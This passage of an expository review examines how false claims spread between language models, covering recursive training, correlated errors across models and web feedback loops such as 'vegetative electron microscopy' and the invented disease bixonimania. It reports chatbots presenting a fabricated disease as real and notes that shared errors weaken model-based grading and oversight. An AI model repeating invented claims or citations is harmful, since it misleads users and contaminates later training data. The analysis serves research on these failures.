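With *a* at 3% and each new batch added to the existing corpus, about 6% of the corpus is false after ten generations and 12% after a hundred. If each batch replaces the corpus instead, the figures are 26% and 95%. The false share rises more slowly with accumulation because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole.

*Collapse or Thrive* reports a similar contrast for test loss, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. Models collapsed when new data replaced the old, but remained stable when they trained on all the accumulated data. When data accumulated but each model trained only on a fixed-size sample of it, performance declined slowly. Such a sample can easily leave out a fact that has only one source. After ten batches the size of the original corpus have been added, a sample of that same size would have a one-in-eleven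 chance of including the obituary.

A stable average loss also doesn't guarantee that a particular fact survives. If each of the ten batches contains one biography that gives the wrong year, 1908, those biographies outnumber the obituary ten to one. Accumulating data therefore offers little protection against a mistake that every generation repeats.

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the existing training text and the researchers added a new batch of human text. They then tested whether the model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 50%. On facts from the oldest batch, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B fell below 75% between the first and second generations. Yet its overall score on Wikipedia facts rose from 64.0% to 69.2%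 over the experiment, presumably because later batches contained facts that the first model had never seen. When training skipped tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 90%, accuracy on the oldest facts did not fall below 75% until after three stages.

The human share of the corpus shrank at every stage of that experiment. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. Likewise, in the recursion, the false share rises towards 100% as the correction rate falls towards zero.

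### What publication passes on

Only some of what a model writes reaches the next training corpus, because people choose which drafts to publish, and search engines and data filters determine which published text later models see. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates the effects of this selection from those of chance.

Without selection, the expected frequency of a rare item stays the same from one generation to the next, but the item can disappear by chance. If it has frequency p and a new batch contains M independent samples, the chance that the batch omits it is (1 − p)^M. A claim that makes up one in a million statements would be missing from a batch of a million statements about 37% of the time. This drift can eliminate a rare correct date as easily as a rare false one.

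The effect of selection depends on what publishers reward. Riis proves that publishing whatever the models tend to write drives the corpus towards text that a model can reproduce from short stretches of context. Rewarding quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure. A later model learns the distribution of the published text, regardless of what the writers discarded. The proofs concern simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, and Riis does not measure factual accuracy.

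The recursion shows how strongly publishers would have to favour true claims. Let r be the chance that a false claim gets published divided by the chance that a true one does, and let o be the ratio of false to true claims in the published text. With no other correction,

$$o_{t+1} = \frac{r\,(o_t + a)}{1-a}, \qquad o^* = \frac{ra}{1-a-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1-a$$

With *a* at 3%, publishing false claims half as often as true ones would keep the false share near 3%. Publishing them 90% as often would let that share rise to about 28%, and at 97% or more, false claims would eventually replace the true ones. Selection can therefore limit errors without correcting any, but it does little if false claims are published almost as often as true ones.

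Selecting text that looks typical can worsen the loss of rare words. In Le's experiments on Wikipedia text, keeping the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability left only 5% of the original coverage of rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. Nakamura and colleagues found no benefit from filtering by the model's own probabilities. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* gives conditions under which filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse, but this filter would not remove the 1908 error if the teacher were confident in it.

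### Why these loops are not forecasts

In practice, developers change the conditions between generations. Filtering can remove false claims, fresh documents can correct others, and a newer teacher may correctly state dates that an older one got wrong. Datasets have also grown, and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that the first three generations of Llama trained on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) imitates this process. A strong labeller supplies verified answers to new questions, and each model trains on all the verified data so far. Every model also starts from the same base model, so it cannot inherit its predecessor's errors through its parameters.

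Even the length of a generation differs between studies. For Keisha and colleagues, it was half a pass through 8,000 short passages, and for Nakamura and colleagues it was a billion tokens. A collapse by "generation 6" is therefore not evidence about the sixth release of a commercial model. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the improvements other researchers report from self-training are due to the people who designed the prompts and filters.

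*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported lower hallucination rates for GPT-5 without claiming to have solved the problem, so errors have not simply accumulated across that series of models. But the lower rate doesn't show how many of the remaining errors came from earlier models, or whether accuracy improved as much on obscure facts as on well-known ones. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues found that accuracy fell over repeated rounds of continued pretraining with a high share of synthetic data, and that realistic curation only partly reduced the effect.

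A smaller loop occurs within the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model often writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for a correct final answer, even if the reasoning contains false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) collected such statements from six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training had rewarded the reasoning, the models chose the false statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The models learned statements they had retracted before answering just as well as the others. Checking only the final answer therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning its own errors, though the test didn't measure how often the models would volunteer these claims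 in ordinary writing.

The supply of fresh text may also depend on the models, since people can ask a language model instead of researching a question. Le describes this with a simple economic model. If research costs 30% of what a correct answer is worth, people keep switching to the language model until its accuracy falls to 70%, at which point asking it is no better than doing the research. If they can check its answer for 5% of that worth and do the research only when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le confirmed these results in simulations, but not with real users.

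## Comparisons of errors across models

If several student models learned from a teacher model that wrongly dates Marta Oldenkott's birth to 3 June 1908, they should all give that date, and comparing their answers might reveal the common source. Researchers have compared hundreds of models and found many correlated errors, meaning that different models give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Shared training data is one possible cause, but so are badly written questions, mistakes in the answer key and a tendency to choose option A on multiple-choice questions.

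### Measuring shared mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted only the questions that both models got wrong:

$$A = \frac{\text{questions on which both models give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both models get wrong}}$$

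If a question has k options and every wrong one is equally likely, two unrelated models that both miss it will give the same wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), or one third when there are four options. If the number of options varies across a test, the chance level is the average of 1/(k − 1) over its questions.

Kim and colleagues applied this measure to the recorded answers on two public leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face mostly uses questions with ten options, and Stanford's Helm uses questions with four.

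| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

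The last three rows come from a regression that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. Models from the same company share more errors, but the effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.3 between average agreement and chance. On Helm, accuracy has a much larger effect than company.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, or about four disagreements in 3,100 questions. Two Llama models known to share a base agreed on only 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models. Agreement this close suggests some direct connection or a mix-up in the recorded answers, but the answers alone cannot show which.

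*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option. A κ of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If both models give the right option a probability of 80% on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.653, so an observed agreement of 0.75 gives κ = 0.28.

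Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. That restriction excludes cases in which a company trained one of its models on the output of another of its models, but not cases in which several companies used the same outside teacher.

The same research found that in weak-to-strong training, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student gained more when its errors differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between κ and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Some of the gain was knowledge that the student got from the teacher. After weak-to-strong training, the student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher had right but that the same student had missed when fine-tuned on correct labels.

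### Invented concepts, law, software and forecasts

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how often models agree on questions that have no true answer. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and mark one of four options as correct. When models answered each other's questions, they chose the marked option 54% of the time. The rate was 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

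The options contained clues. For most of the writers, the marked option was the longest in over half of the paragraph-based questions. But always choosing the longest option would not have reached 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers to 340 questions themselves. Models from before ChatGPT, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, could not do the task, while newer, smaller models could, even without instruction training. The timing would fit a common source in recent web text, possibly including ChatGPT's own output, but it would also fit newer models being better at using clues.

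*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models and found 87% agreement on wrong options, but the agreement expected by chance may be well above one third. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would score 67% on average, and a single failing model would always score 100%. The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that models were grouped by ability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this comparison includes right answers, so accurate models would be grouped together even if their errors were unrelated.

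Models have a much larger choice of wrong answers when they name software packages. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had models write code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. About 22% of the 48,494 crate references were to crates that don't exist. Nearly half of these used the name of a real module, such as "thread" from Rust's standard library, as if it were a separate crate. For each pair of models, Zheng and colleagues divided the number of non-existent names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 0.44 for misused module names but 0.16 for other names, three quarters of which came from a single model.

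The program that extracted the names may have caused some of the overlap. Five of the ten most common names, including "trefcell" and "thashset", look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front. If the program added the letter, its mistake would look like an error shared by several models.

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

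This correlation is hard to interpret because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even though neither had any knowledge or bias to share. Spiro also compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters. For questions resolved before ChatGPT came out, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five data points are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, the common source of the errors would be people rather than a teacher model.

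### Agreement without a common teacher

Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so the chance level of one third is too low for many questions. Suppose that, on every question, 76% of wrong answers go to one option and 12% to each of the other two. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong option on 0.76² + 2 × 0.12² ≈ 61% of the questions they both get wrong, which is about the average on Helm.

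*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the chance level separately for each question. For every pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to measure how often two wrong answers to a question match. After this correction, pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected on ten benchmarks. Some of the remaining excess probably comes from question difficulty, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate and some questions are hard for every model.

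Tieman and Markou also found that pairs of models shared fewer errors on the benchmarks when their answers to open-ended prompts had less similar patterns of text, after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. This is consistent with a shared source but doesn't identify one. The correction can also hide inherited errors. If all 38 models had learned the same false date, the date would look like a tempting option, and the correction would remove the shared error.

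When a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. This could also help explain why accurate models share more errors. Suppose 2% of a test's keys are wrong, and two models make unrelated errors on the rest. If each model's true error rate is 30%, faulty keys account for about 10% of the questions that both appear to miss. If it is 5%, they account for about 88%, because genuine shared errors are much rarer. With four options per question, the models' measured agreement on the questions both appear to miss would rise from about 40% to over 90%, even though they have no source in common.

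Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test had problems of this kind. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", others depended on a document the models never received, and another concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

Shared conventions can have the same effect. For *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four models from different developers on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and examined the six questions on which all four gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the grading program had failed to recognise them. In another case, the models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Only some of the six were clear mistakes, such as a count of 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator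 where the key had 3,536. Liu attributes that mistake to an assumption all four models made. Models could learn such assumptions from ordinary textbooks without training on one another's output.

A preference for one answer letter can also make unrelated models agree. If two models each guess "A" 90% of the time when they don't know the answer, they agree on nearly nine in ten of their shared errors. A mild preference has little effect. If they guess "A" 40% of the time and each other letter 20%, they agree on about 37% of shared errors, compared with 33% if they had no preference.

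*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a test of whether models prefer certain answer letters. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time, and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the right answer, rather than gaps in knowledge shared by some models, which could also produce such groups. When the options moved, a question's place in the pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the places of questions whose right answer had previously been at its new letter, and at most 0.16 with its own earlier place.

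Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Without that model, skill and guessing could explain the pattern's strength, although a smaller irregularity remained. Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four versions of the question. A model guessing with a fixed letter preference would do this at most once in 256 questions. The remaining pattern was barely significant and depended mainly on two pairs of closely related models, including Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini.

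Using the same random seed or worked examples for all the questions also created groups within a single model, though its knowledge could not have changed between runs. No groups appeared when the runs were independent.

Ali's result doesn't overturn the findings on shared wrong answers, because the test records only whether an answer is right, not which wrong option a model chose. The test also had limited power, detecting a second skill half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of simulations. A false birth date for Oldenkott would affect a handful of questions, too few to form a visible group. Ali did not test whether common training data made the related models fail together.

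Finally, models can make the same mistake independently by applying the same rule. In Rust, excluding misused modules, about 86% of the non-existent names were within five character edits of a real crate's name, and a third lacked a hyphen that the real name has, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". Two models that know the general style of package names could both produce such a name without having seen it.

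### Tracing a claim to its source

The more arbitrary a shared error is, the stronger the evidence for a common source. There are about 11,000 days between 1890 and 1920, so two models that invented Oldenkott's birth date independently would rarely both give 3 June 1908. Agreement on 1 January would be weaker evidence, since it is a natural default. Agreement on the year alone would be weaker still, because both models could have estimated it from the dates of her papers.

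Even when models share an arbitrary error, its source could be a teacher model, a web page or a printed book. Searching the training data can narrow this down. Ravichander and colleagues sort models' false statements into three types: those where the corpus contained the correct fact, those where it contained the false claim or a true one that the model took out of context, and those where it contained neither. A statement can belong to the first two types at once if the corpus contains both the correct fact and the false claim.

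Eight models recommended Python packages that do not exist, and between 38% and 72% of these package names, depending on the model, appeared in a pretraining corpus. The lowest figure, 28 of 73 names, is the most reliable because it comes from OLMo, the only one of the eight with public training data. For the other seven, the researchers searched corpora that the developers might have used.

Many of the matching documents contained no error. Some names referred to a file within the same project, a function inside another package, or a package that its developers had since retired or listed under another name. Others, such as "your_module", look like placeholders. The models had taken real names out of context, so several models could make this error after training on the same correct code.

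Ravichander and colleagues got a different result when they asked three models about meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap. They examined 100 invented meetings from each model and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably made up the meetings themselves. Several models may therefore describe the same impossible meeting only because they were given the same prompt.

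To show that a claim in the corpus caused the error, researchers would have to retrain the model without the documents containing that claim, the reverse of the planting experiments. The corpus might also imply the claim without stating it, so it could still be the source even if a search for the exact words finds nothing.

Kim and colleagues sorted models by company and architecture, not by teacher. A more direct test would compare students of two known teachers on questions that the teachers answer wrongly in different ways. If one teacher dates Oldenkott's birth to 3 June 1908 and another to 12 March 1909, each student should repeat its own teacher's date more often than the other's. A tempting option or a faulty answer key would affect both groups alike, so neither could explain the difference. The students would also need similar pretraining data, or a control group trained on text written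 by people, like the baselines that Dankers and Raunak used for translation.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

Whatever causes shared errors, they make agreement less useful for checking facts. Liu measured how often the four models' unanimous answers were right, and how often all four gave the same wrong answer:

| Test | Unanimous answers that were right | Share of all problems with the same wrong answer from all four |
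|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The last column is what Liu calls the shared-error floor. No rule based on agreement can detect these errors, because the models all give the same answer. The floor looks low for GPQA partly because the models were unanimous on only about 13% of its questions, but almost a quarter of those unanimous answers counted as wrong.

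In its simplest form, Liu's formula for the floor with M models is

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a wrong answer is the one that other models also tend to give. The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. (The k in this formula is unrelated to the number of options.)

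If four models are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors, all four are wrong on 0.16% of problems. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, which raises that share to 6.4%, or 40 times as much. If s is 0.8, the floor is about 2.6%. Choosing models from different families helped only a little, since the correlation was 0.52 within one family and 0.68 between repeated samples from a single model.

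The floors for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be too high. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to multiple choice forcing wrong answers to coincide, but MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and four models choosing at random among nine wrong ones would all pick the same one only about once in 700 questions. Tempting options, faulty keys or grading errors are more likely causes. On GPQA, the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, got about half of them right, so Liu may have counted some correct answers as wrong because of the format or grading.

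Ding mainly studied how often a model agrees with itself. On 77% of the GPQA questions in the data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Agreement correlated with accuracy in every model and test, but only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Part of the consistency came from the position of the answer options. The models are no longer current, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But if shared errors have continued to rise with accuracy, newer models also tend to share more of the errors they still make.

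A majority vote among all 15 models in the Colombian test was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the researchers read as a sign that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about as often, so that figure doesn't show how much knowledge was lost in the vote.

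Shared errors also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a mistake that both models made counted as correct. For the same reason, a verifier that learned from the same teacher as the student could approve false claims in the training data.

For a date such as Oldenkott's, the number of independent sources behind the models' answers matters more than the number of models that agree. If three models give 1908 because they all trained on a biography written by one teacher model, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the biography alone. A single model that gives 1911 because it trained on the obituary would be better evidence, even though a majority vote would choose 1908.

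## Cases of false content returning through the web

A student model can inherit an error from a teacher model that no developer chose. Suppose a language model writes a page for a history website and wrongly gives Marta Oldenkott's birth year as 1908. The site publishes the page, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) saves a copy, and a developer trains a new model on the crawl. If the new model repeats the year and someone publishes its answer, the next crawl will contain the error twice.

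Each link in this loop needs its own evidence, because a false answer from a chatbot doesn't show how the claim got there. Two cases have fairly good records. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that appears in scientific papers, and bixonimania is a disease that researchers made up in 2024. Neither case documents the whole loop:

| Link | "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Bixonimania |
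|---|---|---|
| A machine or model produces the falsehood | Yes, scanning software | No, researchers invented it |
| Someone publishes it | Yes | Yes |
| A crawler collects it for training | Probably | Not shown |
| A model learns it | Yes | Not shown |
| A model repeats it | Yes, when given the original passage | Yes, probably through live web search |
| The model's version enters new publications | Suspected | Not shown, though one article repeated the claim |

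### A phrase from a scanning error

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, unlike scanning or transmission electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

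The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently for a different reason. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small slip can turn the name of an ordinary method into nonsense. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from GPT-3.5 all contained it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the team knew roughly when the phrase had entered the training data, Witzenberger told Freethink for *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The team compared what is known about different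 models' data and identified Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

This is strong evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training data, since it could not search the web and was unlikely to produce such an odd phrase by chance. When the phrase entered the training data is less certain. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the garbled scan without memorising it. The test used only passages from the scanned papers, so it doesn't show that a model would use the phrase when asked to describe a laboratory method. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can memorise text without being able to use it elsewhere.

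There is less evidence that models then put the phrase into new papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, found more examples. He suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised the model's text.

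The dates rule this out for some of the papers. Those from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, and the one the chemist noticed was in print by the month of ChatGPT's release, so its authors could have used GPT-3 but not ChatGPT. Most of the articles that Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which is better explained by a mistake in translating from Farsi than by a model used all over the world. When the publisher MDPI corrected another of the papers, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", as one would expect after a mistranslation. Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, which could be due to language models or to fraudsters copying from one another.

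### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Her team published the first blog post about it on 16 March 2024 and later posted two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not gone through peer review.

Both papers contain obvious warnings that they are fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which went online on 26 April, reports that an algorithm detected the disease with 92% accuracy and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It attributes the disease to "blue light" but gives the wavelengths as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, although the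 scale has only types I to VI. Both papers credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a cartoon villain.

A report in *Nature* in April 2026 made the chatbots' answers widely known. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises that report, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the users' questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

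Chatbots rarely suggested the made-up disease bixonimania first. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she entered only the symptoms, the chatbots first proposed conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

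The claim also appeared in a medical journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence in their discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and says research on how it works is under way. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. On 10 April, three days after the *Nature* report, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the other preprint.

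Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, but the interview includes no comparison of their answers before and after the article was published. It is also unclear whether Banchhor and colleagues learned of the disease from a chatbot or found a preprint themselves. This would be a case of a model's output returning to the literature only if they learned of it from a chatbot.

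### Training or live search

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The text of the pages they find goes into the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from one of these pages has not learned the claim, and it may stop repeating it as soon as the page disappears from the search results.

The dates suggest that this is what happened with bixonimania. ThePrint dates the first false answers to mid-April 2024, before either preprint was online, so they must have come from blog posts that were about a month old at most. According to Heilig in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, the AI search engine Perplexity described how common the disease was on 27 April, one day after the preprint that gives a figure of 1 in 90,000 went online. ThePrint dates Perplexity's answer earlier, in which case the figure probably came from a blog post. On either account,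 only weeks passed between publication and answer, while developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl. She was surprised by how quickly the chatbots picked up her posts, and took this as a sign that nobody was filtering the data. She also says that chatbots now take in information from the web in real time, which explains the speed better. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the *Nature* report, which also suggests search or a quick fix by the developers rather than retraining.

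Other accounts blur this distinction. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), calls the chatbots' answers "a direct consequence of their training data and response generation processes". The site labels this explanation as AI-generated, so it is itself a doubtful claim written by a model on a public web page.

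The most direct test of whether models retain what they find through search is to switch search off and ask again. In Search Atlas' *Do LLMs retain or leak retrieved knowledge*, models answered most questions about a recent event correctly with web search, but did not repeat those answers after the testers disabled it. The test was small and Search Atlas sells tools for improving search rankings, but the result is as expected if searching leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

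The wording of the question also matters, because a model that has never seen the word "bixonimania" may still invent a description when asked what it is. The ending "-mania" suggests a psychiatric disorder, so an answer about obsessive behaviour would probably be a guess, but one about pink eyelids and blue light would be hard to explain without exposure to the hoax. Asking about a second invented disease that appears nowhere on the web would show how readily the model makes things up.

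To find out whether a model has learned a claim, testers need to remove the search tool itself, not just the relevant pages. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports an experiment by Fan and colleagues, who left the tool in place but deleted every document that supported the right answer. All the models then did worse than they had with no tools, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models abandoned correct answers when they found nothing to confirm them, so a tester who used this method could wrongly conclude that a model had never learned the claim.

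The same experiment shows why a link in a chatbot's answer doesn't prove where the answer came from. More than half of the search queries came from the models' own reasoning, and when the models found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. A chatbot that cites a page for Oldenkott's birth in 1908 may have learned the year in training and then searched for a page that gave the same year.

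A second test compares the date of the false page with the end of the model's training data. If the data ended first, the model can't have learned the claim from that page. But the end date a developer reports can be misleading, because new crawls contain many old copies of pages and a model's knowledge of one source may end much earlier than its knowledge of another. *LLMLagBench* (2025) therefore estimates the end date from a model's answers. When its testers asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead levels in factory workers' blood, for example, the model relied on older American limits and gave no sign that its training data included a stricter European limit from February 2024.

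If a corpus is open, researchers can search it for the claim itself. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for searching complete training datasets, including for exact phrases. Searching the whole dataset is important for rare claims because a small sample will probably miss them. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) analysed only 1% of Common Crawl's files because of hardware limits. If a claim appeared on five pages, each in a different file, a random sample of that size would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time.

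When a commercial model's training data is secret, finding a page in an open corpus shows only that crawlers could reach the page. The best evidence would combine all three tests: the page is in the corpus, the model was trained after the page was published, and the model gives a specific false answer with search switched off. By 2025, new models could have trained on the bixonimania pages, so an answer from that year might come from training, search or both.

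### Invented references

Language models also cite articles that don't exist. If an author leaves such a reference in a bibliography, other authors may copy it without looking for the article, and a database that builds its entries from bibliographies may list it. Training data that includes these texts would then contain the same false reference in several apparently independent places.

The bixonimania papers show how a bibliography can make a claim look established. They cite articles dated 2022 and 2023 with the disease's name in their titles, although the team did not publish the name until March 2024. One entry is marked "Fictional Reference". A crawler would save these titles with the rest of the text, and a student model might learn the false claim that several research groups had studied the disease.

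In her Scientific American interview, Osmanovic Thunström mentions reports that the number of fake references in academic papers is growing exponentially, but she gives no figures. Fake references are hard to count because a reference missing from a database may be real but misspelled, or may refer to an obscure book.

Even an accurate count would cover only the first part of the loop. To show that a model had inherited an invented reference, researchers would have to find the reference in the model's training data and then get the model to reproduce it without search. References suit this test because, like exact birth dates, they are hard to match by chance.

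### How much of the web AI writes

The amount of machine-written text is growing quickly. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

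The share also depends on the type of site. These figures are six-month averages:

| Domain | Flagged in early 2021 | Flagged in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Almost nobody was publishing AI-written pages in early 2021, so the figures for that period mostly show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. The increase on .gov sites is too small to interpret, because the later figure is only about five of 669 pages.

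*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a much higher estimate. In August 2026, it found that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text, counting pages that AI had only edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. This figure includes a correction for the detector's errors. In its simplest form, such a correction is

$$p = \frac{f - b}{d - b}$$

where p is the true share of AI-written pages, f is the share that the detector flags, b is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, and d is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. If b is 1%, a detector that flags 10% of all pages would have to miss about 60% of the AI-written ones for the true share to be 24%. Detector errors alone may therefore not explain the gap between the two estimates. They may also differ in which pages they sampled and in how much AI editing a page needed in order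 to count.

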